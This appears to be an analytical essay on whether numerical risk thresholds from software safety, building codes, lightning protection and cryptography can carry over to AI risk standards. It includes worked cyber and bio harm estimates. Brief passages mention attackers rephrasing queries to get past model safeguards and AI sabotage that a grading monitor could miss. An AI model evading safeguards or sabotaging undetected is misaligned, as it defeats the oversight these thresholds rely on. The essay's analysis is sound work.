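The link between development practices and failure rates is weaker than the table suggests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought it reasonable to ask for better practices in more critical software, but found little hard evidence of how well the practices worked. They called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what reliability they could claim after following the practices for a given level. The standard's third edition is meant to distinguish more clearly between the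 SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that a component achieves through careful development. That should reduce confusion, but it doesn't supply the missing failure rates.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Some safety requirements are as strict as the lowest failure rate in the SIL 4 band. The best known is the aviation figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did not find this excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They objected that testing could not show that software had met the requirement.

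Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, a tester has to run the program for so long that one failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through:

e^(−T/10⁹) = 0.05

T = 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

This is about 340,000 years for one copy of the program, or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel. A single failure would lengthen the test further. The same calculation gives the minimum testing needed to place a function in each SIL band with 95% confidence.

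| Level | Demands without a failure | Hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 29 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 299 | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 2,995 | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 29,956 | 300 million (34,000 years) |

A shut-off that a plant rarely needs is therefore much easier to test than a controller that runs all the time, if testers can simulate each demand quickly.

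*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, reached the same conclusion. It considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Observing a failure would take more than a million years of testing on average with one unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what the observer believed beforehand. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without one. An observer could conclude from the same test that the program will probably run for a million hours only if they more or less believed so already.

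Both papers looked for ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as bugs are fixed. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose chance of failing on each input dropped from 98% to 0.08% between the first and sixth repairs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the common bugs early, so each remaining one takes longer to appear.

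Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote on each answer. If the versions failed independently, three mediocre programs could together make an excellent system. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard, and different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong.

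A developer's good record adds only a little confidence that its next program will be reliable enough. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable programs in ten attempts, an observer with no other information should give the next one an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92%. That is far below the confidence needed for a one-in-a-billion requirement.

None of this sets a fixed limit on what testing can show. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that people cited them for a universal limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, which they had never proposed. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubts then were whether the simulator was realistic and whether the software that marked each answer right or wrong was correct.

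Aviation's software guidance described good practice instead of setting numerical requirements for software errors, because its drafters had tried to develop such requirements and decided that no available method was trustworthy enough. British nuclear guidance did set a numerical limit. An analyst could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate system. An AI committee could copy the British rule by capping how much risk reduction a developer may claim for any one safeguard, however well it performs in tests.

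### Does the argument apply to AI catastrophes?

The statistics apply to any limit on rare events. Suppose a standard allowed an AI agent at most one catastrophic action in a billion tasks. To show compliance with 95% confidence, a developer would need to run about three billion realistic test tasks without a catastrophe. Time is less of an obstacle than it was in 1993, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. Cost is still an obstacle for long tasks. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price three billion tasks would cost about $500 billion.

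The calculation also assumes that test inputs resemble those in real use. Money would not solve this problem, because people who misuse a model search for inputs that make its safeguards fail. xAI's limit of fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered looks like a failure probability in the SIL 1 band. But an attacker who tried 20 unrelated phrasings against a safeguard that failed 5% of the time would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, and could then share the successful phrasing. The draft of IEC 61508 that BSI published requires analysts to consider malicious acts when they identify hazards, but leaves detailed security requirements to other standards.

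The evidence would also go out of date. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program. AI developers replace whole models within months. Years of safe use of one model would be evidence that the next is safe only if the two were similar in the ways that matter. In 1993 there was no convincing measure of such similarity even for ordinary software.

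Finally, someone has to recognise any catastrophic actions in the test record. People could not read three billion transcripts, so software would have to do most of the grading. If the software consistently missed one kind of sabotage, the results would show none of it, however many tests the developer ran.

The argument mostly does not apply to capability thresholds, because they concern events that are common in testing. A laboratory can investigate in days whether a model can solve more than 20 of 50 tasks. Testers need only 29 consecutive failures to show that a model succeeds in fewer than one attempt in ten, if they have brought out its full ability. The argument is a much stronger objection to risk thresholds set at very low probabilities. A committee could still write such a threshold, and experts could estimate whether a model met it, but no feasible test would settle a disagreement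 between them.

Developers can sometimes avoid estimating a tiny probability by arguing that a model is unable to cause the harm. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that good software development practice is evidence that a program may contain no faults, not that it fails at a particular rate. METR relied mainly on the argument from inability in its first review of Anthropic's models, but this argument gets weaker as models improve.

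### AI inside safety functions

Standards committees have already had to decide whether AI can have a SIL, because manufacturers want to use it in safety functions. For example, a camera system might stop an industrial robot when it recognises a person nearby. SC 42 addressed such uses in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

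The report sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well existing safety standards fit it.

| Class | Can developers show that the AI is safe enough? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards |
| II | Not with those standards alone, but they can identify additional methods that would show the necessary properties |
| III | No, and they cannot identify a suitable set of additional methods either |

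It also grades uses of AI by their effect on safety. Combining the class with the use gives a qualitative ranking of risk, with no failure probability. One reason for the caution is that developers often use machine learning where nobody can write a complete specification for testers to check the results against. If the system keeps learning in service, its behaviour also moves away from what they tested.

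The draft third edition of IEC 61508 covers class I software, covers class II only in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, and does not extend its software requirements to class III. A SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs any of the three, so a chip could have a SIL for its random failures while the neural network running on it had none. A large language model would probably belong to class III today, because nobody can specify all its correct outputs or point to an accepted set of methods for verifying them.

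TS 22440 is still in preparation. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on a draft of its third part, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Because it is a Technical Specification, it can be approved without a cap on opposing votes. BSI's scope statement includes AI within a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system.

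If a conventional device provides the protection, nobody has to assign a safety integrity level to the AI. For example, a speed limiter can stop a robot arm whatever its AI controller commands, and engineers can calculate the limiter's failure probability in the usual way. This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because a safeguard against help with biological weapons has to classify text by its meaning rather than compare a speed with a fixed number. Developers generally use another machine-learned model for that, and they would have to show that it was reliable too.

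## Stating acceptable risk as a number, in buildings and in AI

The committee behind IEC 61508 left others to decide how much risk is acceptable, but some committees that write rules for buildings have set a figure themselves.

### The Eurocodes and the number 3.8

EN 1990 is the first of the Eurocodes, ten European standards for designing load-bearing structures. For an ordinary building, its first edition recommends a "reliability index" of 3.8 over 50 years. The index, β, compares a structure's safety margin with the uncertainty about its strength and its load. In the simplest case:

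β = (average strength − average load) ÷ √(SD of strength² + SD of load²)

Suppose a beam's strength averages 180 units with a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of 15, and the heaviest load it will meet in 50 years averages 85 with an SD of 20. The margin is 95 and the combined uncertainty is √(225 + 400) = 25, so β is 95/25 = 3.8. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the load has about a 7 × 10⁻⁵ chance of exceeding the strength, or 1 in 14,000. If the load's SD were 25, β would fall to 3.3 and failure would be almost eight times as likely.

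The recommended index depends on how bad a failure would be. It is 3.3 for buildings where little is at stake, such as farm sheds, and 4.3 for those where many people could die, such as grandstands. These correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 117,000.

Few designers calculate β. The drafters used it to choose simpler numbers, called partial factors, which increase the loads and reduce the strengths used in design calculations. The basic factors are 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the weight of a floor, and 1.5 for variable loads, such as people and furniture. A beam that carries 10 units of each must be strong enough for 13.5 + 15 = 28.5 units. An inspector can check that sum without knowing anything about probability.

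The choice of 3.8 reflected the cost of building, the number of people a failure might kill, damage to the environment, and consistency with older codes. Engineers initially disagreed about the target, and those published around 1985 ranged from 3.3 in a Belgian document to 4.3 in some documents from an international concrete committee. Taken at face value, a target of 4.3 allows less than a fiftieth as many failures as a target of 3.3. JCSS's *Target Reliability*, from an international group of structural safety specialists, treats the target partly as an economic choice. Strengthening an existing building usually costs more than making a new one strong, so the target for an existing building should usually be lower. The target can also be lower for a structure that will stand for less than ten years.

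Older codes helped because engineers could calculate β for designs that had already stood for decades. Engineers can use the resulting probability to compare designs, but not to predict how many buildings will collapse, because the calculation leaves out human error, which plays a large part in real failures.

The number appears in an annex as a recommendation and does not bind anyone directly. Countries can choose their own values for many of the factors. *The Eurocodes* (2022), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the standards as a way to prove that a building meets the EU's essential requirements and as a basis for public contracts. The law states the main requirement, "mechanical resistance and stability", without a probability, and the committee supplies a number that makes it usable.

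Because countries set some parameters themselves, one target can produce different levels of safety. *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs* (Markova, Sousa and colleagues) examines the reliability that results from each country's parameters. The committee published a second edition of EN 1990 in March 2023, according to Genorma's *EN 1990:2023* (2023), and a draft amendment is already in progress. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) tests whether the new factors deliver the reliability that the standard prescribes. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) reports that the targets were still under discussion. The Joint Research Centre nevertheless credits the committee with "exemplary levels of international consensus", so its members could evidently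 agree on a text while still disagreeing about the reliability targets.

### Earthquakes and lightning

ASCE 7, the American standard for loads on buildings, allows a much higher risk from earthquakes. Since 2010, its design maps have used a target of a 1% chance that an ordinary building collapses in an earthquake within 50 years.

Engineers combine two estimates to draw these maps. Seismologists estimate how often each strength of shaking will occur at a site. Structural engineers estimate how likely a building is to collapse at each strength, assuming a 10% chance of collapse at the shaking shown on the map. Engineers then adjust the mapped shaking until the building's total chance of collapse is 1% over 50 years.

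Earlier maps had used the shaking with a 2% chance of occurring in 50 years, which gave buildings in different regions unequal chances of collapse. The 1% target was close to what those maps already achieved across much of the western United States, so the committee was largely stating an existing level of risk and extending it to other regions. The committee also kept a cap on the design shaking close to some active faults, including in parts of coastal California, which allows the risk there to exceed 1%.

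For lightning, the 2010 edition of IEC 62305-2 gives 10⁻⁵ a year as a typical tolerable risk of death or permanent injury. (A new edition followed in 2024.) An engineer estimates the risk by adding up products of this form:

risk = dangerous events per year × chance of damage × loss per event

Suppose lightning strikes a building once in 50 years, always does damage if the building has no protection, and on average kills one in a thousand of the people inside. The annual risk to each person is 0.02 × 1 × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the tolerable level. The lowest class of lightning protection reduces the chance of damage to 0.2 and the risk to 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the tolerable level. Lightning detectors provide good data on the number of strikes. The losses are harder to know, so the standard gives typical values, and two engineers assessing the same building should get similar answers.

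| Standard | What the number limits | Number | Approximate yearly equivalent | Who else can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 1990 | Structural failure under ordinary loads | 7 × 10⁻⁵ in 50 years | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | Each country, through its national annex |
| ASCE 7 | Collapse in an earthquake | 1% in 50 years | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | States and cities, when they adopt a building code |
| IEC 62305-2 | Death or permanent injury from lightning | 10⁻⁵ a year | 10⁻⁵ | The public authority responsible |

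The yearly figures are not directly comparable, because a failed beam may hurt nobody and a collapse may kill hundreds. Still, the earthquake target is about 150 times the one for ordinary loads, and cost is a large part of the reason. Making every building safe in the worst conceivable earthquake would be extremely expensive, while making a floor beam somewhat thicker is cheap.

These cases show that a consensus committee can name an acceptable risk. But each committee had decades of designs to copy from, and a public authority could overrule it.

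### From an accepted risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose that AI companies and regulators first decide how much risk is acceptable, then analyze how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and finally find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards. In daily decisions they would rely mainly on the capability threshold, because testers can measure capabilities more reliably than risk. In the Eurocodes, β is likewise the risk threshold, and the factor of 1.5 is the simpler rule that people apply.

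They caution that a risk threshold should inform a capability threshold but not determine it, because estimates of AI risk are so uncertain. A company might keep a capability threshold that is too lenient according to its risk model, either because the capability has large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the model.

They found that most regulators seem to copy their acceptable risk levels from other industries or countries. Many accept the same individual risk of death, 10⁻⁶ a year. Limits on accidents that kill many people vary far more. Across the industries and countries in one survey, the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, a factor of 100,000. A committee that looked to other fields for an AI number could therefore choose from a very wide range.

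Expected harm can be moderate even when there is a small chance of catastrophe. The Dutch nuclear regulator's limit addresses this by requiring an accident ten times as deadly to be a hundred times less likely. It allows a probability of 10⁻⁵ a year for an accident that kills 10 people, 10⁻⁷ for one that kills 100, and 10⁻⁹ for one that kills 1,000.

A limit on AI risk would also need a time period and a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. Twelve months would suit a company's planning, but developing a biological weapon may take several years, so the harm could fall outside that period. If the baseline includes the models that competitors are expected to release, each company could justify its own risk by pointing to everyone else's. Koessler and colleagues also want the increase stated in absolute terms, which avoids the problem with uplift ratios.

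### An expected-harm calculation for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues tried such a calculation in July 2026. Their formula for expected harm (attempts × chance of success × harm per success) has the same form as the one for lightning. They apply it to ten kinds of cyberattack, which they call pathways, and add the results. They then repeat the calculation for the extra attacks that a model with the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview might cause if anyone could use it online.

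The baseline of $500 billion a year comes from three other researchers, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates. They scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, and used worldwide spending on security as a further check. Their total includes money spent on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

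| Attackers | Pathways | Baseline harm per year | Harm added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled, in large numbers | Phishing for passwords; common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Ordinary criminal groups | Email fraud; ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Skilled groups | Ransomware against large firms; data theft and extortion | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
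| Elite groups | Attacks through unknown flaws; attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| States and their equals | Disruption of infrastructure; compromise on a national scale | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for each pathway so that they add up to $500 billion. The table therefore provides no independent evidence that ordinary fraud causes more harm than elite attacks.

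Ransomware against large firms shows how the calculation works. The baseline assumes 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% chance of success and $4 million in harm per success, which comes to $100 billion. The model is then assumed to add 10% more attempts, each with a 60% chance of success:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The 60% comes from Mythos Preview's six completions in ten attempts on TLO, a small and weakly defended simulated network, so it may be far too high for real companies. The paper also contains a second estimate of the same probability. It multiplies the chances of getting through each phase of an attack, most of which come from a study of ransomware against smaller firms:

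0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.084

The two estimates differ sevenfold, and Anterola and colleagues say they have not resolved the difference. Other plausible changes also alter the answer substantially.

| Change to the inputs | Harm added by this pathway |
|---|---|
| None | $12 billion |
| Chance of success is 8.4% instead of 60% | $1.7 billion |
| All cybercrime costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion | $2.4 billion |
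| All cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year | $24 billion |
| Existing attackers also use the model, and their success rises from 50% to 60% | $32 billion |

The paper's main calculation counts only additional attacks. The last row assumes that existing criminals adopt the model too, in which case 55,000 attempts at a 60% success rate would cause $132 billion in harm, $32 billion above the baseline. The highest figure in the table is about nineteen times the lowest, even though each row changes only one assumption.

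### Release conditions and the cyber floor

The same model is less dangerous if fewer criminals can access it. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the model is released, set at 1 for public online access.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | 1 | $67.9 billion |
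| Anyone can use it online, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Only customers whom the developer has vetted | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.3 billion |
| Only the developer's staff | Almost 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The factor for vetted customers rises with the attacker's skill, because a state can set up a convincing front company, which a petty criminal usually cannot do. The paper presents the multipliers, none of which comes from measurements, as targets for future audits of identity checks, monitoring and resistance to theft.

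It uses $1 billion as a reference point, from the American state laws on catastrophic risk. To get below that, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them (1 ÷ 67.9). The target ranges from 7% if cybercrime losses are $100 billion to 0.7% if they are $1 trillion, the two ends of the 90% interval. The comparison is loose because the laws refer to a single incident, while the model adds up millions of small frauds over a year.

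The estimated yearly harm from public release stays above $1 billion under very different assumptions. Even with the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI as the baseline, the added harm would be about $2.3 billion. But the calculation does not separate dangerous models from others, because the estimate is still $49.9 billion for a model that never completes TLO, almost all of it from phishing, fraud and common malware. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts at TLO, so a $1 billion limit would have ruled out public access to it as well. Either the inputs exaggerate the harm, or $1 billion is too strict a yearly limit, or the public has been accepting very large losses in return for useful models. The calculation leaves out benefits, so it cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

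It also assumes that AI does not help defenders. This matters most for phishing and fraud, which make up 73% of the total and where Anterola and colleagues think AI defences are most advanced. If defences cancelled three quarters of that part, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

The paper's final cyber threshold, or "floor", is any completion of TLO within a fixed computing budget. Anterola and colleagues say this floor would stand even if the dollar estimates changed. They also propose two higher floors, one for models that find unknown flaws by themselves and one for models that carry out an entire break-in against a hardened target. AI systems had already passed the first of these higher floors for open-source software.

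This is the main difference from the Eurocodes. European engineers could calculate new partial factors if they raised β, but nobody could calculate a new TLO score if a legislature halved the acceptable harm from AI-enabled cybercrime. The risk model gives a reason to have a threshold and helps to compare forms of release, but it does not yet determine where the threshold should be.

### Why biology has no floor

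For biological weapons, the researchers use the same formula but don't fill in any numbers, because sophisticated attacks are too rare to provide them. Experts can estimate how likely a hypothetical group would be to succeed at each stage, but there is no record of past attacks to check those estimates against.

The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies their chances of success. If planning succeeds half the time and the remaining stages together succeed once in 10,000 attempts, the overall chance is 1 in 20,000. A model that made planning certain to succeed would double that to 1 in 10,000. A rule based only on the ratio would count this as a doubling, even though the absolute risk would remain small and no further improvement in planning could raise it.

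Anterola and colleagues therefore want a future floor to count help with the practical stages that now hold attackers back, where hands-on skill and materials matter most. They suggest setting it at a doubling of the chance of success, as estimated by experts who state their uncertainty. But existing tests mostly measure knowledge. On one test of virology troubleshooting, leading models scored about 52% and experts 22%, and some tests of planning knowledge are now too easy to be informative. No existing test covers the whole chain, is still hard for the best models and is backed by several companies.

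The practical barriers may not last either. Laboratory automation and specialised design software are reducing some of them, and an attacker who fails by one route may have another. A committee could describe the evidence it needs for a biological threshold, and a research consortium is working on methods to collect that evidence. But any number the committee chose today would come from expert judgement alone.

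### Measuring speed for automated AI research

Automated AI research has no record of past harm, and any harm would come indirectly, through faster progress in every other dangerous capability. Anterola and colleagues therefore measure the speed of progress instead. Their threshold is progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later:

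(161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

The company had gained about 16.4 points a year between two earlier models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio is 2.7, well below five. Starting the comparison from Opus 4.6 gives a ratio of 3.3, but that model came only 61 days before Mythos Preview, which is too short a period to count.

A ratio of 2.7 over four and a half months puts Anthropic about seven months ahead of its old trend. The proposed threshold corresponds to 12 months ahead, so Mythos Preview was more than halfway to it. The calculation does not show why progress sped up, because more computing power would produce the same result as AI that did research. Anterola and colleagues argue, however, that rapid progress might justify extra safeguards whatever its cause.

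This threshold is the easiest of the three for a committee to adopt, because outsiders can calculate it from published scores. It is also the furthest from a statement of acceptable risk. Nobody has shown that progress becomes dangerous at five times the trend rather than four. The number comes from what three companies had already promised, much as the first aviation limit came from existing aircraft.

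### Networks of probabilities

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends a different kind of risk model, the Bayesian network. This is a diagram of uncertain facts joined by arrows, in which each fact has a probability that depends on the facts whose arrows lead to it. When new evidence changes one probability, software updates the others.

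The paper's example is phishing, and its diagram includes the quality of an AI's writing, the strength of email filters and whether an employee opens the message. It draws the connections but does not put a full set of numbers on them. An experiment it cites can supply a few for illustration. AI-written messages persuaded 54% of recipients to click, the same rate as messages from human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose that half of all phishing emails reach this expert standard and that filters miss 10% of both kinds. The chance that an email gets through and succeeds is:

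0.10 × (0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 3.3%

If better models raised the expert share to 90%, the result would be 5.0%. If filters also improved to miss only 2.75%, as an AI model did in the same experiment, the result would fall to 1.4%. The network can also be used to infer a likely cause from its effect. If an employee has clicked, the chance that the message was of expert quality rises from 50% to 82%.

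A network can therefore include defences, which the calculation by Anterola and colleagues leaves out. It can also represent links between attacks, for example when stolen passwords lead to ransomware, and it can carry a range of values through to the answer instead of a single estimate. But it needs much more data. Someone would have to estimate how every fact depends on the others, and review the structure of the diagram as attackers change their methods. International standards are typically revised every five years, which would be far too slow to keep up with those changes.

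The Berkeley researchers criticise existing thresholds for treating danger as a yes-or-no matter. They are right that the underlying risk changes gradually, but a developer must still decide whether to apply a safeguard. A network's estimate of a 30% probability of intolerable risk does not settle whether 30% is enough to act on. The researchers acknowledge that defining intolerable risk "remains a societal, not statistical, challenge", and they propose no definitive threshold.

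### Do precise numbers hide guesses?

Koessler and colleagues take seriously the objection that all these methods make guesses look like measurements. A company that wants to release a model can choose favourable inputs and obtain a low estimate with an "added veneer of plausibility". In the ransomware calculation, it could use 8.4% instead of 60%, cite a published paper for the choice, and cut the estimated harm by 86%.

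They reply that companies already decide how much risk to accept whenever they release a model, whether or not they write the decision down. This applies well to thresholds that describe harm in words. To decide whether a model would add expected harm "at severe scale", Google DeepMind has to assume something about how many attacks there would be, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage they would do. The wording doesn't show those assumptions, and two careful people could make very different ones.

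The reply is weaker for thresholds that describe a capability. Testers can establish that a model has broken into a hardened network without estimating how many criminals would use it. Such a threshold still rests on a guess that the risk becomes unacceptable at this capability and not at a lesser one. Leaving that guess unstated does less damage to the test, because testers can still agree on whether the model reached the threshold.

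When a calculation is written out, other people can find its mistakes. Readers can see that the cyber model contains two incompatible success rates, and that it rates even models with no success on TLO as unacceptable. Nobody could have found either problem in the phrase "severe scale". Readers couldn't make these checks if a committee published only the final number, so a standard would have to include the inputs, their ranges and the reasons for choosing them.

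A standard could also set the inputs, as the lightning standard does with its typical losses. Every developer would use the same success rate and the same estimate of cybercrime, so none could choose a convenient figure. The results would be comparable even if some inputs were wrong, though everyone would make the same error. As another safeguard, Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack, so that no one person can control the total.

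Common errors are easier to correct when estimates can eventually be checked against what happens. The central calculation implies that cybercrime would grow by about 14% if a model with Mythos Preview's abilities became available to everyone. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty about the current total, but surveys that asked the same questions every year could detect a rise even if the exact total remained unknown. For biological weapons, the only comparable evidence would be the attacks that a threshold is meant to prevent.

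## Cryptographic key lengths, a limit tied to attack cost and revised on a schedule

Cryptographers set minimum key lengths by estimating how much computing an attacker would need to break a key. They don't estimate the deaths or financial losses that a broken key would cause. Other specialists can check the computing estimate, and for a long time it went out of date slowly enough for officials to publish expiry dates for key lengths years ahead.

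### Strength in bits

A key of n bits (binary digits) has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. If an attacker can do no better than that, the attack takes up to about 2ⁿ operations, and cryptographers say the cipher has a security strength of n bits.

Attackers often have a faster method than trying every key, so a key's strength can be much lower than its length. *Determining Strengths For Public Keys Used For Exchanging Symmetric Keys* (Orman and Hoffman, 2004) gives the general rule for calculating strength, which is to estimate the minimum number of operations that would break the system and take the base-two logarithm. If the best attack takes 2¹¹² operations, the strength is 112 bits, however long the key is.

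RSA, a system for signing data and exchanging keys, shows the difference. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who factors that product can work out the private key. Factoring is far easier than trying every key, so RSA keys have to be long. Elliptic-curve systems rely on a different mathematical problem and can use shorter keys.

Crypto++'s *Security Level*, a page of software documentation, reproduces a table of equivalent key lengths from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The last column below is not NIST's and assumes an attacker who can perform 10¹⁸ operations a second.

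| Security strength | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key | Time to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 1024 bits | 160 to 223 bits | 14 days |
| 112 bits | 2048 bits | 224 to 255 bits | 165 million years |
| 128 bits | 3072 bits | 256 to 383 bits | 11 trillion years |

The RSA column reflects the cost of the number field sieve, long the fastest published way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. For a number N, the leading term of that cost is:

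cost ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

For RSA-1024, ln N is about 710 and the work needed to factor the key is e^60.1, or 2^86.8. For RSA-2048, ln N is about 1,420 and the work is e^81.0, or 2^116.9. The longer key therefore takes about 2³⁰ (roughly a billion) times as much work to factor.

The formula leaves out smaller terms, so it compares keys better than it estimates the work needed to break one. If RSA-1024 counts as 80 bits of security, as in NIST's table, the formula gives 110 bits for RSA-2048 and 132 for RSA-3072. NIST lists 112 and 128, which are the strengths of two standard ciphers. The four-bit gap for RSA-3072 is a 16-fold difference in the attacker's work. An error that large would badly distort an estimate of cybercrime losses, but a key's owner can offset it by adding about 200 bits to the key.

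Public factoring attempts have also tested the trend. A team that factored a 768-bit number in 2009 estimated that a 1024-bit one would be about a thousand times harder, and the formula gives a factor of about 1,200.

### Who sets the minimum

NIST, a government agency, publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone and then decides for itself. Federal agencies have to follow its cryptographic standards. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order of June 2026, also requires officials to propose a rule that would make many federal contractors comply by the end of 2030. NIST is therefore much closer to a regulator that consults widely than to an ISO committee.

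A web certificate confirms a website's identity, and browsers accept it only if it comes from an issuer they trust. Issuers and browser makers set common rules for these certificates in the CA/Browser Forum, where a proposal needs two thirds of the issuers' votes and a majority of the browser makers'. The Forum is closer to a consensus body than NIST is, but it followed NIST on the minimum length for RSA keys. It required 2048-bit keys in website certificates that would still be valid after 2013, the year NIST stopped permitting 1024-bit keys.

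Browser makers have more power in the Forum than their votes give them, because they can refuse certificates whatever the result. In 2019 the Forum voted on cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 397. The browser makers all voted in favour, but the issuers rejected it by 20 to 11. Apple imposed nearly the same limit on its own from September 2020, and issuers complied because they could not sell certificates that iPhones would reject.

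### How 1024-bit keys and SHA-1 went out of use

NIST originally planned to stop accepting 80-bit strength, including RSA-1024, after 2010. Bos, Kaihara and colleagues (2009), in *On the Security of 1024-bit RSA and 160-bit Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, judged the risk of continuing to use RSA-1024 small until at least 2014. NIST then added an intermediate stage, making 80-bit strength acceptable through 2010, deprecated from 2011 to 2013 and disallowed from 2014 (reproduced in the blog post *NIST Security Strength Time Frames*, 2012). Organisations may still use a deprecated algorithm but accept some risk by doing so.

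The dates apply to new protection. An agency that is no longer allowed to sign documents with a 1024-bit key may still check signatures it made earlier, so it does not have to discard its archives when the limit changes.

SHA-1 took longer to leave the web. It is a hash function, which reduces a document to a short fingerprint. Certificate issuers signed the fingerprint, so if an attacker can make two documents with the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. The general method for finding such a pair takes about 2⁸⁰ operations. In 2005 researchers published a method that takes about 2⁶⁹.

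| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | Microsoft announces that Windows will reject SHA-1 website certificates from 2017 |
| End of 2013 | NIST's deadline for federal agencies to stop making SHA-1 signatures |
| October 2014 | CA/Browser Forum votes to ban new SHA-1 certificates from January 2016 |
| October 2015 | Symantec, a large issuer, withdraws a proposal to allow them for another year |
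| February 2016 | Mozilla, which makes Firefox, permits an exception for a payment company |
| February 2017 | Google and a Dutch institute publish two files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint |

Symantec's customers wanted more time because some of their equipment could not handle the replacement for SHA-1. While the Forum was discussing the extension, researchers estimated that finding two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash would cost only $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing, and Symantec withdrew the proposal. The payment company Worldpay had more than 10,000 card terminals that still needed SHA-1, so Mozilla let Symantec issue the company a few short-lived certificates.

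The web finished moving off SHA-1 about three years after NIST's deadline, just before the first public collision, in which two different files had the same SHA-1 hash. The objectors argued about the cost of replacing equipment, but never showed that SHA-1 was safer than the researchers thought. Their argument became hard to sustain once the cost of an attack was published.

### The timetable for replacing RSA and elliptic curves

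If attackers' computing power doubles every 18 months, they can overcome one more bit of security strength in that time, so moving from 80 to 112 bits adds 48 years of protection. Because this growth is predictable, NIST could approve 112-bit strength through 2030 many years in advance. *NIST Releases Draft of SP 800-131A Rev3 for Upcoming Algorithm Transitions* (Archer, 2024) describes a draft that would raise the minimum to 128 bits after 2030.

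A sufficiently large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at any practical key length, so NIST is replacing the algorithms instead of lengthening the keys. Nobody has built such a machine, but attackers could store encrypted data now and decrypt it if one is built. NIST published three "post-quantum" standards in August 2024. It sorts the new algorithms into security categories by comparing them with standard ciphers and hash functions, because the cost of a quantum attack is too uncertain to express as an exact number of bits.

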